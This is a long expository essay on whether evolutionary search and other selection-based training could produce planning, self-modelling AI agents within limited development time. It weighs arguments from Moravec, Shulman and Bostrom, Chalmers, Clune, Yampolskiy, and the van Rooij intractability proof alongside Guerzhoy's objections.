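# Whether artificial selection can produce sophisticated agents within limited development time

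## What is meant by selection, a self-modelling agent and development time

Biological evolution took billions of years to produce animals that plan ahead, cope with unfamiliar problems and keep track of their own bodies. Artificial intelligence (AI) research is about seventy years old, and developers train a single system in weeks or months. Can trial and selection inside computers produce agents with these abilities in so little time? The roboticist Hans Moravec argued as early as 1976 that it could. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people achieved it, and he thought evolved minds show in the same way that intelligence is possible. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined each premise of this argument and found that it depends on several unsettled questions, including how much work evolution did.

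In biology, "artificial selection" means breeding, as when a farmer decides which cows have calves. In the debate about AI, it means selection among programs, or among the things a program does. The answer to the question depends on how broadly the term is defined. Today's best-known AI systems owe very little to selection if the term covers only populations of mutating programs, but selection is nearly everywhere if it covers all training that rewards success. The term "self-model" is equally broad, ranging from a robot's record of the length of its arm to an agent's idea of its own future. "Limited time" could mean seventy years, a number of generations or a number of computer operations.

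### Variation, heredity and selection

Godfrey-Smith (2007) observes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the usual summaries of natural selection combine variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Perhaps the most cited version, from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and that offspring tend to share their parents' success.

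In one of his examples, the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it, and added RNA as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, which produced variation among the copies, and it then copied those mistakes, which is heredity. When the mixture also contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in number and one mutant took only 2.0.

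Suppose such a flask starts with one mutant for every thousand originals and the ingredients never run out. The mutants match the originals in number after about 39 minutes and outnumber them by roughly forty to one after an hour. The resistant molecules spread because they leave more copies, even though nothing in the flask aims at resistance. Without the chemical, both types double every minute, so there is still one mutant for every thousand originals. The chemical is part of what computer scientists call the fitness function, the rule or environment that determines which variants remain.

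Lewontin points out that the principle works with any mechanism of inheritance and does not require variants to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster. He applies the same conditions to molecules, cells, organisms and whole populations. A computer program that a machine copies with small changes also meets them.

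### Three ways to change a system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose a developer wants a network that plays noughts and crosses.

In evolutionary search, the developer makes a hundred networks with different parameters and lets each play many games. The developer keeps the ten with the most wins for the next round, adds copies of them with small random changes, and discards the rest. Only total wins count, so if a network makes a brilliant move but loses most of its games, the move is discarded with the network.

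Reinforcement learning needs only one network. The network plays, sometimes trying a move at random, and the training program makes the moves that led to good results more likely next time. The program can give feedback on single positions within a game, so it can reinforce good opening moves even when the network plays the endgame badly.

In its simplest use, gradient descent doesn't require any games to be played. The developer supplies a set of positions, each labelled with the right move. The computer measures how far the network's answer is from the right one, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts all the parameters together. Pretraining, the first and longest stage in making a language model, works this way. The examples are text written mostly by people, and the right answer is the next word.

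Developers who train a large network by reinforcement learning normally use gradient descent as well. In reinforcement learning, the feedback comes from the system's own attempts, and gradient descent is the method for changing the network's parameters in response to that feedback.

Evolutionary search is selection in the narrow sense, because it copies the members of a population with random changes and makes more copies of the fitter ones. Reinforcement learning has no population or offspring, but it tries variants and strengthens those that score better, so it is selection in the broad sense. In *Selection by consequences*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1984) treats an individual animal's learning as a second kind of selection, alongside natural selection, and the evolution of cultures as a third. He allows that machines made by living things can show selection too.

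Gradient descent on fixed examples is the awkward case. It tries nothing out, so on a plain reading it is not selection even in the broad sense. The mathematics is less tidy. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and gradient descent as the same equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the numbers being improved (traits in biology, parameters in a network) and Δθ for the change in them. The force f is the slope of performance, meaning how much performance improves as θ rises. M sets how far a given slope moves θ. The term b covers other effects such as momentum, and ξ is random noise.

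A toy example shows how selection matches gradient descent. Half of a population has a trait value of 1 and half has a value of 3, and the second half leaves three times as many offspring, so the average rises from 2 to 2.5. In Frank's terms, relative fitness climbs from 0.5 to 1.5 between the two values, which is a slope of 0.5. M is the variance of the trait, which is 1, and multiplying the slope by M gives the rise of 0.5. If a single network has one parameter at 2 on the same slope, gradient descent with a step size of 1 also moves it to 2.5. A computer calculates the slope for the network, whereas births and deaths reveal it in the population.

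Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained networks by randomly mutating the parameters and using a rule to accept or reject each mutation. They proved that when the mutations are very small, this process, averaged over many runs, is gradient descent. Their simulations also showed the correspondence for mutations of ordinary size, in shallow and deep networks. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that their acceptance rule comes from physics and has nothing to do with how populations evolve. Starting instead from inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, he concludes that ordinary gradient descent faithfully simulates an evolving population if one adds random noise whose variance equals the variance supplied by mutation minus any growth in the population's own variance. Adam, a widely used form of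 gradient descent, qualifies only if its momentum term is changed. The derivation covers only asexual populations whose traits vary continuously, which excludes most animals.

It would be a mistake to read too much into this, because Frank himself says that his law is a way of writing down change, not an empirical hypothesis. An average over many runs also doesn't show how many trials went into each step, which matters when time is short. So it seems best to call reinforcement learning selection and to keep the name gradient descent for training on fixed examples, while recognising that the two are more similar than they look. Developers also use selection in a broad sense whenever they train several versions of a system by gradient descent, test them and build on the best.

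### Agents, and what makes one sophisticated

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. This definition is broad enough that it arguably includes a bacterium that swims towards sugar and a noughts-and-crosses program. People who ask about sophisticated agents mean something more, and it helps to name signs of sophistication that an observer could check.

One ability is keeping to a goal over many steps, including after a setback. Another is coping with situations that neither training nor ancestry prepared the system for. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, with no prior training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

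Planning, which means choosing an action for its expected later effects, is harder to observe from outside. A noughts-and-crosses program trained by reinforcement learning can seem to plan because it sets traps several moves deep, yet it can do this without searching through future moves, since long training has already given the right positions high scores. To tell whether a system is planning, an observer has to change something, for example by closing the usual route to the goal, and see whether the system finds another route without further training.

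A system can also show some of these signs without the others. Chess programs look many moves ahead and beat any human, yet, as Shulman and Bostrom remark, their methods do not transfer easily to other tasks. One common definition of general intelligence therefore requires success at many goals in many environments. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) cites that definition but rejects its underlying idea that intelligence is something a system has in itself. For him, calling a system intelligent is a judgement about how it handles particular situations. Even readers who doubt this can accept the practical advice that a claim that selection produced a sophisticated agent should come with a list of the situations in which the agent was tested.

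### Four grades of self-model

A self-model is information that a system holds about its own body, abilities or internal states and uses to act or predict. The stored length of a robot's arm is a self-model if the controller uses it when reaching for a cup, but a serial number in the robot's memory that its software never reads is not.

That example belongs to the lowest grade, a model of one's body: its shape, its position, and what its parts can do. The mirror test for animals is meant to detect something close to this. A researcher marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches that spot on its own skin. According to a review cited by Shulman and Bostrom, elephants pass.

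A model of one's abilities and knowledge covers facts such as being able to lift ten kilos or being unreliable at long division. A program has a model of this grade if it passes a question on to a person because it predicts that it will answer it wrongly.

Abilities change slowly, but a model of one's internal states has to keep up with what is happening inside the system now, such as how uncertain it is about an answer or which of two goals is guiding its behaviour. Evidence for this grade is hard to interpret in a language model, because it has learned from human writing and can produce fluent sentences about inner states whether or not anything inside it tracks them. A convincing test would alter the state and check that the system's report of it changes accordingly.

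The most demanding grade of self-model represents the system as lasting through time. A system with such a model treats its past record, present condition and future as belonging to one thing, and acts accordingly. It might leave notes because it expects to resume the task itself, or turn down a small gain today that would prevent it from acting tomorrow.

A system need not acquire the grades in that order. A language model has no body in the ordinary sense but could still have a good model of what it knows. No grade implies consciousness by definition. Each is defined by what information a system holds and how it uses it, which leaves open whether there is anything it feels like to be that system. Klotz similarly distinguishes general intelligence from consciousness, and holds that a system might have either without the other.

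### Three measures of development time

Calendar time is the obvious measure of development time. The table's dates for life and *Homo sapiens* come from Klotz. Shulman and Bostrom give an upper limit of a billion years for nervous systems. They note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, already had a very primitive nervous system.

| | Time |
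|---|---|
| First life | 3.7 to 4.0 billion years ago |
| First nervous systems | between about 560 million and 1 billion years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago |
| AI as a field of research | about 70 years so far |
| One training run of a large model | weeks to months |

Researchers usually date the field of artificial intelligence from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, though Alan Turing had sketched a machine that would learn from "pleasure" and "pain" signals in 1948. The length of evolution's development time depends heavily on where one starts counting, since roughly three billion years passed before the first nervous system appeared. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that much of what evolved in that period is irrelevant to engineers, who can run computers on electricity and need not reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. They also note that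 the computer scientist Eric Baum disagrees. He thinks some of this early evolution mattered for intelligence, because the way genomes came to be organised made later evolution more effective.

Generations count the rounds of copying and selection. Our species has had about 12,000, at 25 years each. Spiegelman's RNA, at its fastest, would double that many times in a little over eight days. Population size also matters, since a thousand variants per round means a thousand trials. Baum guessed, very roughly, that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Counting generations hardly applies to systems trained by gradient descent, because they improve through a long series of small updates to one network, and an update is not much like a generation.

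We can at least compare evolution with every kind of training by the amount of computation each uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can count the FLOPs in a training run fairly directly. For evolution, somebody has to decide what to count. Shulman and Bostrom propose counting the activity of neurons over the animals' lives, reasoning that testing each variant is usually the part of evolutionary search that takes the most computation. Their totals are far more than any computer of their day could perform.

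Faster computers can do the same computation in fewer days, but they shorten development only when the tests can run inside the computer. Shulman and Bostrom think that if the variants were robots that had to be tested in the physical world, repeating important stretches of evolution might take millions of years, however fast the chips were.

Given these definitions, people take three positions. Some hold that engineers can outpace evolution, because they can choose what to select for, skip most of what evolution had to build and run trials much faster. Others hold that the time is too short, because evolution needed far more trials, and perhaps far more luck, than any research programme can have. Still others hold that evolution is the wrong comparison, because today's systems learn mainly by gradient descent from what people have already written, so the length of evolutionary history is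 weak evidence of how long they need.

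## The case that engineers can outpace evolution

Optimists argue that if variation and selection produced intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it too, and much sooner. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, supported this by arguing that evolution and engineering work in much the same way. Both involve trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining them, and in both the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts.

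Building in stages makes the problem manageable. Suppose a device has twelve parts, each of which can be one of ten types. Testing every possible device would take a trillion trials. Finding four good modules of three parts each would take only 4,000, plus some planning to fit them together. The result would probably be less efficient than the best possible device. Moravec thought life had arisen in stages like this, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. Since engineers can also work in stages, he concluded that nothing found in nature can be impossibly hard to design.

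Moravec compared AI with human flight, which had been held back by engines too weak for their weight. Once engines were strong enough, aircraft far surpassed birds within a few decades. Moravec believed that slow computers were holding AI back in the same way. He estimated that the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, that electronics could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might match people "perhaps by the next decade".

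In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a set of unsigned notes on a draft, an early reader doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster. By Moravec's figures, a newer computer of the day needed about nine hours to process one picture as fully as human vision does. The reader argued that if only speed were missing, somebody should have been able to demonstrate a program that sees, but very slowly.

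The comparison with flight better supports a narrower point, that the length of bird evolution was a poor guide to how long engineers would need. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic from before the aeroplane, who objects that birds took billions of generations and that people might have to breed flying machines through repeated crashes. The essay's data on engines favour the sceptic's opponent, who forecast the aeroplane from the date when engines would match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. But this is a single case, and people cite it because the engineers succeeded.

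Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the reasoning into two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution needed no prior intelligence, so people should in principle be able to use theirs to get the same result much faster.

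Chalmers also considers the objections that evolution may have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. In reply, he adds to both premises the condition that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first one instead. Chalmers was cautious about dates. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one-half.

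### Two versions of the argument

Neither Moravec's argument nor Chalmers's requires engineers to copy evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom therefore separate the argument about how hard the problem is from the argument about repeating evolution's search on computers.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | Evolution produced human intelligence. | Evolution produced human intelligence. |
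| Shared premise | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. | If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. |
| Distinctive premise | If it was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the relevant selection on a human timescale. |
| Further premise | If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long. | None |
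| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level AI before long. | Evolutionary search will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence. |

"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, so most planets with life also develop intelligence. If Earth was instead one of a tiny number of lucky planets, both arguments have a false premise. Our existence alone does not rule out such luck.

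The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes very little understanding on the engineers' part. They could run the search and end up with an intelligent program that none of them could explain. But the search requires a lot of computation, and Shulman and Bostrom doubt that enough will be available, since their upper bound on the amount needed was more than a century of steady hardware progress away.

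The argument from problem difficulty has no such requirement, because engineers may use any method, including one that evolution could never have reached. It depends instead on how good engineers are at solving this kind of problem. Either argument can therefore hold even if the other fails. Someone may think of a shortcut even if simulating evolution always takes too much computation, and a fast enough computer might find intelligence by trial and error even if nobody thinks of a shortcut.

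### What an engineer could do better

Even the argument from evolutionary algorithms does not require engineers to repeat all of natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom list several inefficiencies in it that they think an engineer could fairly easily avoid.

Engineers' most obvious advantage over evolution is that they can select directly for intelligence. They can keep the programs that solve problems best and ignore everything else about them. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, and being clever is only one way to do that.

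Greater intelligence can also require an animal to use more energy or have a longer childhood, and in a dangerous environment the animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Selection can then remove the cleverer variant. Where cleverness helps only a little, weak selection spreads each improvement slowly, which delays any later improvement that builds on it. An engineer can choose not to penalize a program for the resources it uses, and can let it run until it has had time to learn.

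Much of the selection in nature acts on traits other than intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for example, adapt to each other for generations without making the parasites or their hosts any more intelligent. Mutation is also wasteful because the same lethal mutations keep recurring, whereas an engineer can record which changes always fail and stop trying them. Because similar changes tend to have similar effects, an engineer can also use the result of one trial to predict others.

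Finally, a lineage can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. An engineer who notices this can try larger changes or set tests that gradually get harder. The essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* adds that a programmer can find the faulty part, think about how to fix it, and post the solution online. Other programmers can use it the same day, while a useful gene in one animal species rarely passes to another.

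All this makes it plausible that engineers could produce sophisticated agents with much less computation than evolution used, but nobody knows how much less. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the argument might need as many as 30.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, argues that the most obvious item on the list, selecting directly for intelligence, would probably fail. He borrows the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's example of trying to breed human-level intelligence by giving IQ tests to bacteria. Every bacterium would fail, so the scores would give no basis for choosing which ones to breed. Clune thinks misleading scores are an even worse problem, because a search that follows them can improve steadily until it reaches a mediocre design and then get stuck. He remarks that the way to invent the microwave oven was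 to invest in radar, not to reward engineers for heating food faster.

If Clune is right, some of evolution's apparent waste may have been necessary, because traits that evolved for other purposes later proved useful for thinking. A graded series of tests would help with the bacteria only if somebody knew which tests to set and in what order. He accepts that aiming directly at a skill can work when the learner already nearly has it.

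### Algorithms that generate AI

Clune proposes automating the choice of tests along with nearly everything else. In what he calls the manual approach, researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then have to combine dozens or hundreds of them in a single machine. An AI-generating algorithm would instead start from something simple and learn the components itself. The plan has three parts, which Clune calls pillars.

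**Architectures.** The architecture of a neural network is the arrangement of its units and connections. People have usually designed architectures by hand, but an algorithm can search for good ones. Clune reports that by 2019 architectures found this way had outperformed human designs on CIFAR and ImageNet, two common tests of image recognition.

**Learning algorithms.** Here training has an inner loop, in which a network learns one task, and an outer loop, in which another algorithm adjusts the network so that it learns the next task better. Animals developed similarly, with evolution as the outer loop and each animal's own learning as the inner one. The outer loop can also use gradients instead of evolution, as it does in much of the work that Clune describes. One of his group's methods handled 600 tasks in sequence, where ordinary networks overwrite old skills with new ones.

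The algorithm must also invent the worlds in which its agents learn, define success in each, and present them in a useful order. Clune considers this the hardest and least studied part. A fixed world limits what agents can learn. A program that practices only Go, for example, will never learn to drive or write poetry. His group's first attempt, a program called POET, evolves simulated terrains alongside the agents that cross them and sometimes moves an agent from one terrain to another.

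Clune gave two reasons for optimism. Learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision after 2012, and evolution is the only approach we can be certain works, because it has already produced general intelligence from simple beginnings. He thought his approach was more likely than not to produce general AI before the manual one, though he was highly uncertain.

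The appeal to evolution proves less than it seems to, because Darwinian evolution had a whole planet and what Clune himself calls unfathomable amounts of computation. Engineers need a version that runs on the computers we will have in the coming years, and Clune leaves open how to abstract one from the original.

### Whether superhuman AI must be open-ended

An algorithm of this kind is no use if it runs out of new things to learn. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, turn this into a general requirement. They define an open-ended system by how well an observer can predict what it produces. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system must meet two conditions:

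- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, some later product is always harder to predict, but seeing more products always helps predict the next ones. A television showing random noise fails on novelty, because a viewer soon learns the statistics of the noise and has nothing more to learn. If the television keeps switching to a new, unrelated kind of noise, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

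Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system, which by definition must outdo every human at a wide range of tasks, must be able to make discoveries that build on earlier ones, because people extend their own abilities this way. In their view, a model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot do this, because an observer who has learned everything in the collection will find nothing new in the model. They admit that retraining on new data and models' ability to respond to new material in a prompt both weaken this point. They also do not rule out assembling a dataset from which a model could learn to make discoveries, but they think collecting it in advance is unlikely to be efficient.

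Their examples show how hard it is to combine open-endedness with breadth. AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, kept finding strategies that experts found surprising and could learn from, but it could play only Go. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, was more general, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

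One difficulty is that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a system would stop being open-ended for people if its inventions became too complex for them to follow, but it would hardly be less intelligent. It is also unclear why a system must keep discovering things forever to be superhuman, when a few decades of discovery might be enough.

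In 2024 Hughes and colleagues believed that only a few steps might remain. They suggested combining large pretrained models with reinforcement learning, self-improvement, automatic task generation and evolutionary search. Language models have learned much of what people find interesting, so they can propose sensible changes to a text or program and select which results to develop further. FunSearch, which evolves programs that represent new mathematical knowledge, was an early example in a narrow field. This approach is very different from Clune's plan to start with something simple, which nobody has yet fully carried out.

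Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also wants AI to learn from evolutionary biology but is much less satisfied with current methods. Erden argues that networks trained by gradient descent still lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and that the usual remedy of mixing in old examples takes more and more resources as an agent's history grows. Clune's 600 tasks make Erden's claim that current methods are "completely incapable" of such continual learning seem too strong. But 600 tasks prepared by researchers are a much easier test than a lifetime of unplanned ones, and an open-ended agent could hardly do without continual learning.

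### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

The third premise of the argument from problem difficulty is that if evolution produced intelligence, engineers soon will too. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this premise can easily beg the question. We can infer from evolution's success at most how hard it is to find intelligence through vast numbers of blind trials. We would need to know how many of those trials a researcher's insight can replace to infer how hard it is for a few thousand researchers, and evolutionary history contains no information about that.

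We also can't assume that engineers can do whatever evolution did. Rabbits survive and reproduce in the wild, and Shulman and Bostrom themselves mention the technical difficulty of creating robots that could do the same. Moravec would answer that such a robot cannot be impossibly hard to design. He may well be right, but the work could still take several centuries.

Confidence in engineers therefore needs some other basis, and too much of it makes the evolutionary argument pointless. If engineers could soon solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, it doesn't matter whether intelligence was one of them. The evolutionary evidence matters only to people who think engineers can match what blind search finds without great luck but may not be able to do more.

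The history of AI research is a natural source of independent evidence. In 2010 Chalmers read it as a warning, because every method, including artificial evolution, had gone through a cycle of optimistic predictions and disappointment. By 2019 Clune could point to the success of learned systems in computer vision, which counts in favour of the engineers. But those systems learned by gradient descent from pictures that people had collected and labelled, so their success is weak evidence of how quickly evolutionary search could produce an agent from scratch.

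## The case that the time is too short

Researchers have run evolutionary search on computers since the 1950s. If engineers can repeat evolution's achievements in a fraction of the time, this work should have produced something impressive by now, and some sceptics think it has not. Others cite a proof that no feasible amount of training could produce a human-like mind. Still others hold that only a living thing can be an agent with goals of its own.

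### The record of evolutionary search

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy imagines what Darwin would have predicted about simulated evolution if he had known about computers. Darwin would have expected it to produce things about as complex as those in nature. He would also have expected scientists to leave their simulations running indefinitely, because longer runs would keep giving new results, and even schoolchildren to know which digital organism was the most complex. None of these predictions had come true by 2018.

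Yampolskiy sets a modest standard for success. He calls a program non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. Evolutionary search has to produce such a program from scratch and without human help. He found no case in the literature that met this standard.

The evolved programs Yampolskiy did find were often tiny. A system called AI Programmer needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the program ended in random characters with mismatched brackets. Printing "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy admits this is an extreme example, but he considers it representative. He also cites a review which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops (one repeated block of instructions inside another).

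Evolutionary search has had successes outside this standard. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* reports that it has rivalled human designers at tasks from controlling finless rockets to patching software bugs, although its solutions tend to be limited in complexity. John Koza, who established the field of evolving programs, reported two patentable inventions from a 28.8-day run on a 1,000-node machine. Yampolskiy classes such results as optimization and thinks most progress has come from using more computation to search more possibilities, much as a random search would.

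The comparison with random search is too harsh on selection. There are about 2 × 10²⁴ possible strings of 17 letters and spaces, so random guessing would almost certainly miss "I love all humans" in six million rounds, even with a million guesses in each round. Selection clearly helped, although people had chosen the phrase in advance.

Yampolskiy considers several explanations for the poor record. He doubts that thousands of researchers all programmed Darwin's idea incorrectly. He also doubts that the environments are too simple, because the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are complex. He seems to dismiss this explanation too quickly, since a complex environment helps only if it rewards small steps towards complex behaviour. He mentions that Darwin's theory may itself be incomplete, but would accept this explanation only after ruling out all the others.

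Yampolskiy ends up blaming both a shortage of computation and the nature of software, which have very different implications for development time. If computers are too slow, the problem shrinks as they get faster. He quotes an estimate that human evolution took about 10⁵⁰ operations, counting the copying of DNA and the making of proteins, at a time when all the world's computers could perform about 10²⁰ per second. But he also quotes two computer scientists who count generations instead and put the number since life began at about a trillion, which is fewer than the steps a phone's processor takes in an hour.

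Faster computers would help much less if the difficulty lies in software itself. Yampolskiy argues that working programs are scattered so thinly among the possible ones that small improvements rarely lead from one to another. Deleting a single bracket, for example, can stop a program from working. However, the way variants are generated makes some difference. In the simulations described in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, the search could go faster when mutations favoured patterns that short programs can generate. The largest objects in those experiments had only 256 bits, so the results are weak evidence about large programs.

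However, agents can also be evolved as neural networks instead of source code. A slight change to one parameter of a network usually changes its behaviour only slightly, so selection can improve networks in small steps, which it cannot do with source code. The failure to evolve software is therefore weaker evidence against evolving agents than Yampolskiy assumes when he concludes that highly sophisticated agents are unlikely.

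Yampolskiy's own article also contains a good reply to the argument from the record. Research on artificial neurons began in 1943, and until about 2010 anybody could reasonably have asked why artificial networks performed so much worse than natural ones. The reason turned out to be mainly a lack of data, computation and good software engineering, plus a few missing ideas. Decades of disappointing results can therefore precede rapid improvement, though they don't guarantee it. Yampolskiy also thought the computation needed for evolution was much further out of reach than what neural networks had needed.

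Later systems have made some of Yampolskiy's claims out of date. He quoted with approval the view that automatic programming is "a contradiction in terms", yet language models now write functional software. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, lists this among their achievements, even while arguing against the way developers train them. Yampolskiy also judged that, as of 2018, researchers could not evolve software or other complex or novel artefacts. FunSearch, which evolves programs, has since produced new mathematical results, but it does not meet his requirement of starting from scratch because it relies on a pretrained language model to propose the changes.

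He partly anticipated this, since he thought general AI would probably come first and then help to evolve software, making evolved programs a product of AI rather than its cause. The language models behind such systems did come first, though they may fall short of general AI.

These developments do not refute his main claim, because none of them evolved a non-trivial program from scratch and without help. He says an experiment that did would prove him wrong. For agents, the corresponding result would be a population that starts as random networks and produces an agent that can plan and handle unfamiliar situations. Digital evolution experiments, in which self-copying programs compete in a simulated world, are attempts in that direction.

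### A proof about learning from human behaviour

A valid proof of impossibility would be permanent, unlike a poor record, which can improve. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable. A problem is intractable if every method of solving it takes time that explodes as the problem grows. When the problem's size, n, is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, which a computer can do easily, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

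Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that responds in a human-like way to new situations. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours and B_s for those that people might show in situation s. The program A succeeds if

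Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program's response is one a person might give. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be such a response, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. Here n measures how long a description the situations need. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show 10 of them, random choice looks human 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, since the required probability of success can be equally small.

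Van Rooij and colleagues make her job easier in other ways too. Her data contain no errors or sampling bias. She may use any training method, including ones not yet invented, and they guarantee that a suitable program exists. Their result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that no tractable method can find the program even under these conditions.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.

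Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method. We could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new strings. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if none did, we could be nearly certain that there was no such program. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out. Ingenia's method therefore cannot exist. (As usual in this field, the conclusion rests on the unproven but widely held assumption that no fast method can solve the class of problems called NP-hard.)

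Van Rooij and colleagues say that any system built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or like one coherent part of it, such as language or reasoning. Building the parts separately would not help, they argue, because engineers who could build and join them quickly would have a fast way to build the whole. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say that rigorous tests will expose their errors. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to development time, concluding that existing systems cannot realistically have the general abilities that people have because they took hours, months or years to create, not millennia or eons.

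Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the theorem is not about human behaviour. The examples in Ingenia's problem are described as coming from people, but the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on the peculiar strings in Hirahara's puzzle. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn every pattern that some fast program could produce, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

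To show that the proof contains an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the pictures in ImageNet, the image-recognition test that Clune mentioned. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those pictures is intractable, although neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, a trivial task.

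A problem can be intractable in the worst case and easy in the cases people care about. Guerzhoy's example is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. No known method is fast for all formulas, but there is a fast one for formulas whose clauses each contain at most two terms. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People playing chess follow the rules of chess, so a learner can ignore most conceivable responses to a position. Learners also have inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some kinds of pattern over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a bias suited to natural images, and nobody has proved that a bias suited to human behaviour is impossible.

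The proof might be repaired by finding a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that no feasible number of examples would reveal the rule. Guerzhoy replies that people would usually need pen and paper for this, and the rule may become learnable if the examples include the intermediate steps. A learner will also fail when the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, but that failure is unsurprising and we learn nothing interesting about intelligence from it.

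Guerzhoy's objection also undermines the claim that, because Ingenia works under ideal conditions, the real task must be at least as hard as hers. Perfect data make her task easier, but having to cope with arbitrary patterns may make it much harder. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour has been shown to be learnable. That question is still open, and I expect any answer to come from evidence about human behaviour in particular.

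Even a repaired theorem would show only that imitating people is intractable, not that producing other sophisticated agents is. Ingenia has to match what people do. Natural selection never had such a target, and it produced crows and octopuses, which can plan and cope with new situations without behaving like people.

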